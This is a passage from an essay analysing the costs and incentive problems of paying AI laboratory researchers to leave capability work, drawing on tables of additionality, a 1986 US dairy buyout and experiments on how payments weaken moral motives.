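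The match could even discourage people from leaving. Suppose an early employee has $10 million of unvested shares and plans to give half of them away with a three-for-one match. If shares that vest in future also qualify for the match, resigning would lose her $5 million and her chosen charities $20 million. A generous person may therefore find it harder to resign than someone who only wants to be rich.

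### What a buyout would cost

A buyout would pay people inside the laboratories to stop. Suppose a funder pays 200 researchers $5 million a year each to leave capability work, for a total of $1 billion a year. If 60 per cent of them would have left anyway, the scheme has caused only 80 extra departures, at $12.5 million a year each. Additionality is the share of supported people who would not have held back without the support, here 40 per cent. The cost of each extra departure is the payment per person divided by the additionality.

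| Share who would have left anyway | Extra departures | Yearly cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | $6.25 million |
| 60% | 80 | $12.5 million |
| 72% | 56 | $17.9 million |
| 90% | 20 | $50 million |

The 72 per cent comes from the stop-smoking trial. If its estimates are right, about 28 per cent of the people who passed the final test after receiving the offer would not have passed without it. The other 72 per cent cost the trial very little, because the smokers were staking their own money. A buyout pays everyone in full, including people such as Jacob Coxon, who left without being paid to.

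A funder can't easily screen out researchers who would have quit anyway, since anyone who hopes to be paid has a reason to say she would otherwise stay. Asking for bids would make this worse, because researchers who are about to resign would accept less than those who love their jobs. The lowest bids would therefore come from the people whose behaviour would change least.

In 1986, when the country was producing too much milk, the US government paid dairy farmers to stop producing it. Farmers named the price at which they would slaughter or export their whole herd and stay out of dairying for five years, and the government accepted about 14,000 of the lower bids. Some of those farmers would presumably have retired or gone bankrupt anyway. The participants may well have kept to the agreement, but the remaining farmers produced more. National milk production dipped slightly in 1987 and by 1988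 was higher than before the scheme.

Anthropic's staff could pay for a buyout. One billion dollars is about 4 per cent of the estimated value of their charitable pledges, or nearly 5 per cent of the $21 billion or so they were worth at the lower share price of 23 November. With the company's match, the total would cover the scheme for decades. But the donors choose the causes, and many of them care most about global poverty or animal welfare. Donor-advised funds also generally can't make grants to individuals, so the money would have to go through a charity that could show a public benefit in paying multimillionaires to stop work. That charity would have the same conflict of interest as any funder that depends on laboratory shares.

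The delay might also be short. The method of Cunningham and colleagues described earlier implies that a laboratory that permanently lost 80 of its 1,000 researchers would fall about nine days behind, or less than four if replacements made up for 60 per cent of their work. Buying out the very best researchers would cause a longer delay, but $5 million a year would not tempt someone who had been offered $250 million over four years.

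Supporting people before they join a laboratory would be far cheaper. Paying off $50,000 of debt for each of 1,000 doctoral students would cost $50 million once, a twentieth of the buyout's annual cost. Many of these students would never have joined a laboratory anyway, so the share whose choice changed because of the payment could be even lower. Even at 5 per cent, the programme would cost $1 million for each student whose choice changed.

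### Joining in order to be bought out

The incentive to join a laboratory in the hope of a buyout could be large. If a recruit thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will want three years of buyout payments at $5 million a year, the scheme is worth $3 million to her on average when she joins. The laboratory could then offer her up to $3 million less and still hire her, so part of the funder's money would help the laboratory recruit.

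The number of people who can join a laboratory to qualify for the payments and then leave is limited by the number of posts. A laboratory that hires someone who plans to leave has usually turned away another candidate, so by the replaceability argument, most of her capability work would have been done without her. The main harm is the added expense for the funder. If 50 people a year joined, worked for the shortest qualifying period and left, each new group would add $250 million a year to the funder's costs for as long as the payments lasted.

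Even if the funder paid only people hired before the announcement, a rumour of the scheme could keep current staff in their jobs. A researcher who is ready to resign in March has a strong reason to wait if she hears that payments may start in September, and she would spend those six months doing capability work. The funder could avoid this by also paying people who had resigned in the previous year, although the scheme would not have caused any of those departures.

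### Payments that weaken a moral motive

Small payments can make people less willing to do something they would have done on principle. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in Israel with 180 high-school pupils, who collected door to door for charity in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1 per cent of what they raised, paid from a separate fund, averaged 154 shekels, and pairs promised 10 per cent averaged 219.

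In another study, published in 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini observed ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them began fining parents 10 shekels, about $3 at the time, for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, apparently because parents came to see lateness as a service with a price. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the new level. A forfeitable deposit could have the same effect on a restraint pledge if the sum is small. A researcher who would have been ashamed to break her word might feel that losing $20,000 had settled the matter, and the shame might not return after the scheme ended. The smokers' deposits apparently did not have this effect, but nobody regarded their smoking as a broken promise to other people.

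In the earlier worked example, a researcher gave up $2.3 million a year by working at a nonprofit. If restraint worked like collecting for charity, paying researchers 1 per cent of that sum ($23,000) or 10 per cent ($230,000) would persuade no more of them to hold back than paying nothing. But the pupils didn't need money to knock on doors, whereas a pledger has to pay her rent. The students whose university replaced their loans with grants became more willing to take public interest jobs, probably because the grants removed an obstacle rather than rewarding that choice. A funder could follow that example by paying a pledger's living costs, describing the payment that way, and not offering bonuses for each year she keeps her word.

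In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found that offering women about $7 to become blood donors cut the proportion who agreed by almost half, while men's willingness did not change significantly. The drop disappeared when women could give the money to charity. This suggests another approach, in which a funder gives a sum to a cause of the pledger's choice for each year that she stays out of capability work, much as Anthropic matches its staff's gifts. She would still bear the full cost of leaving, so people would have less reason to call her a paid campaigner, but the payment would not help a colleague who cannot afford to leave.
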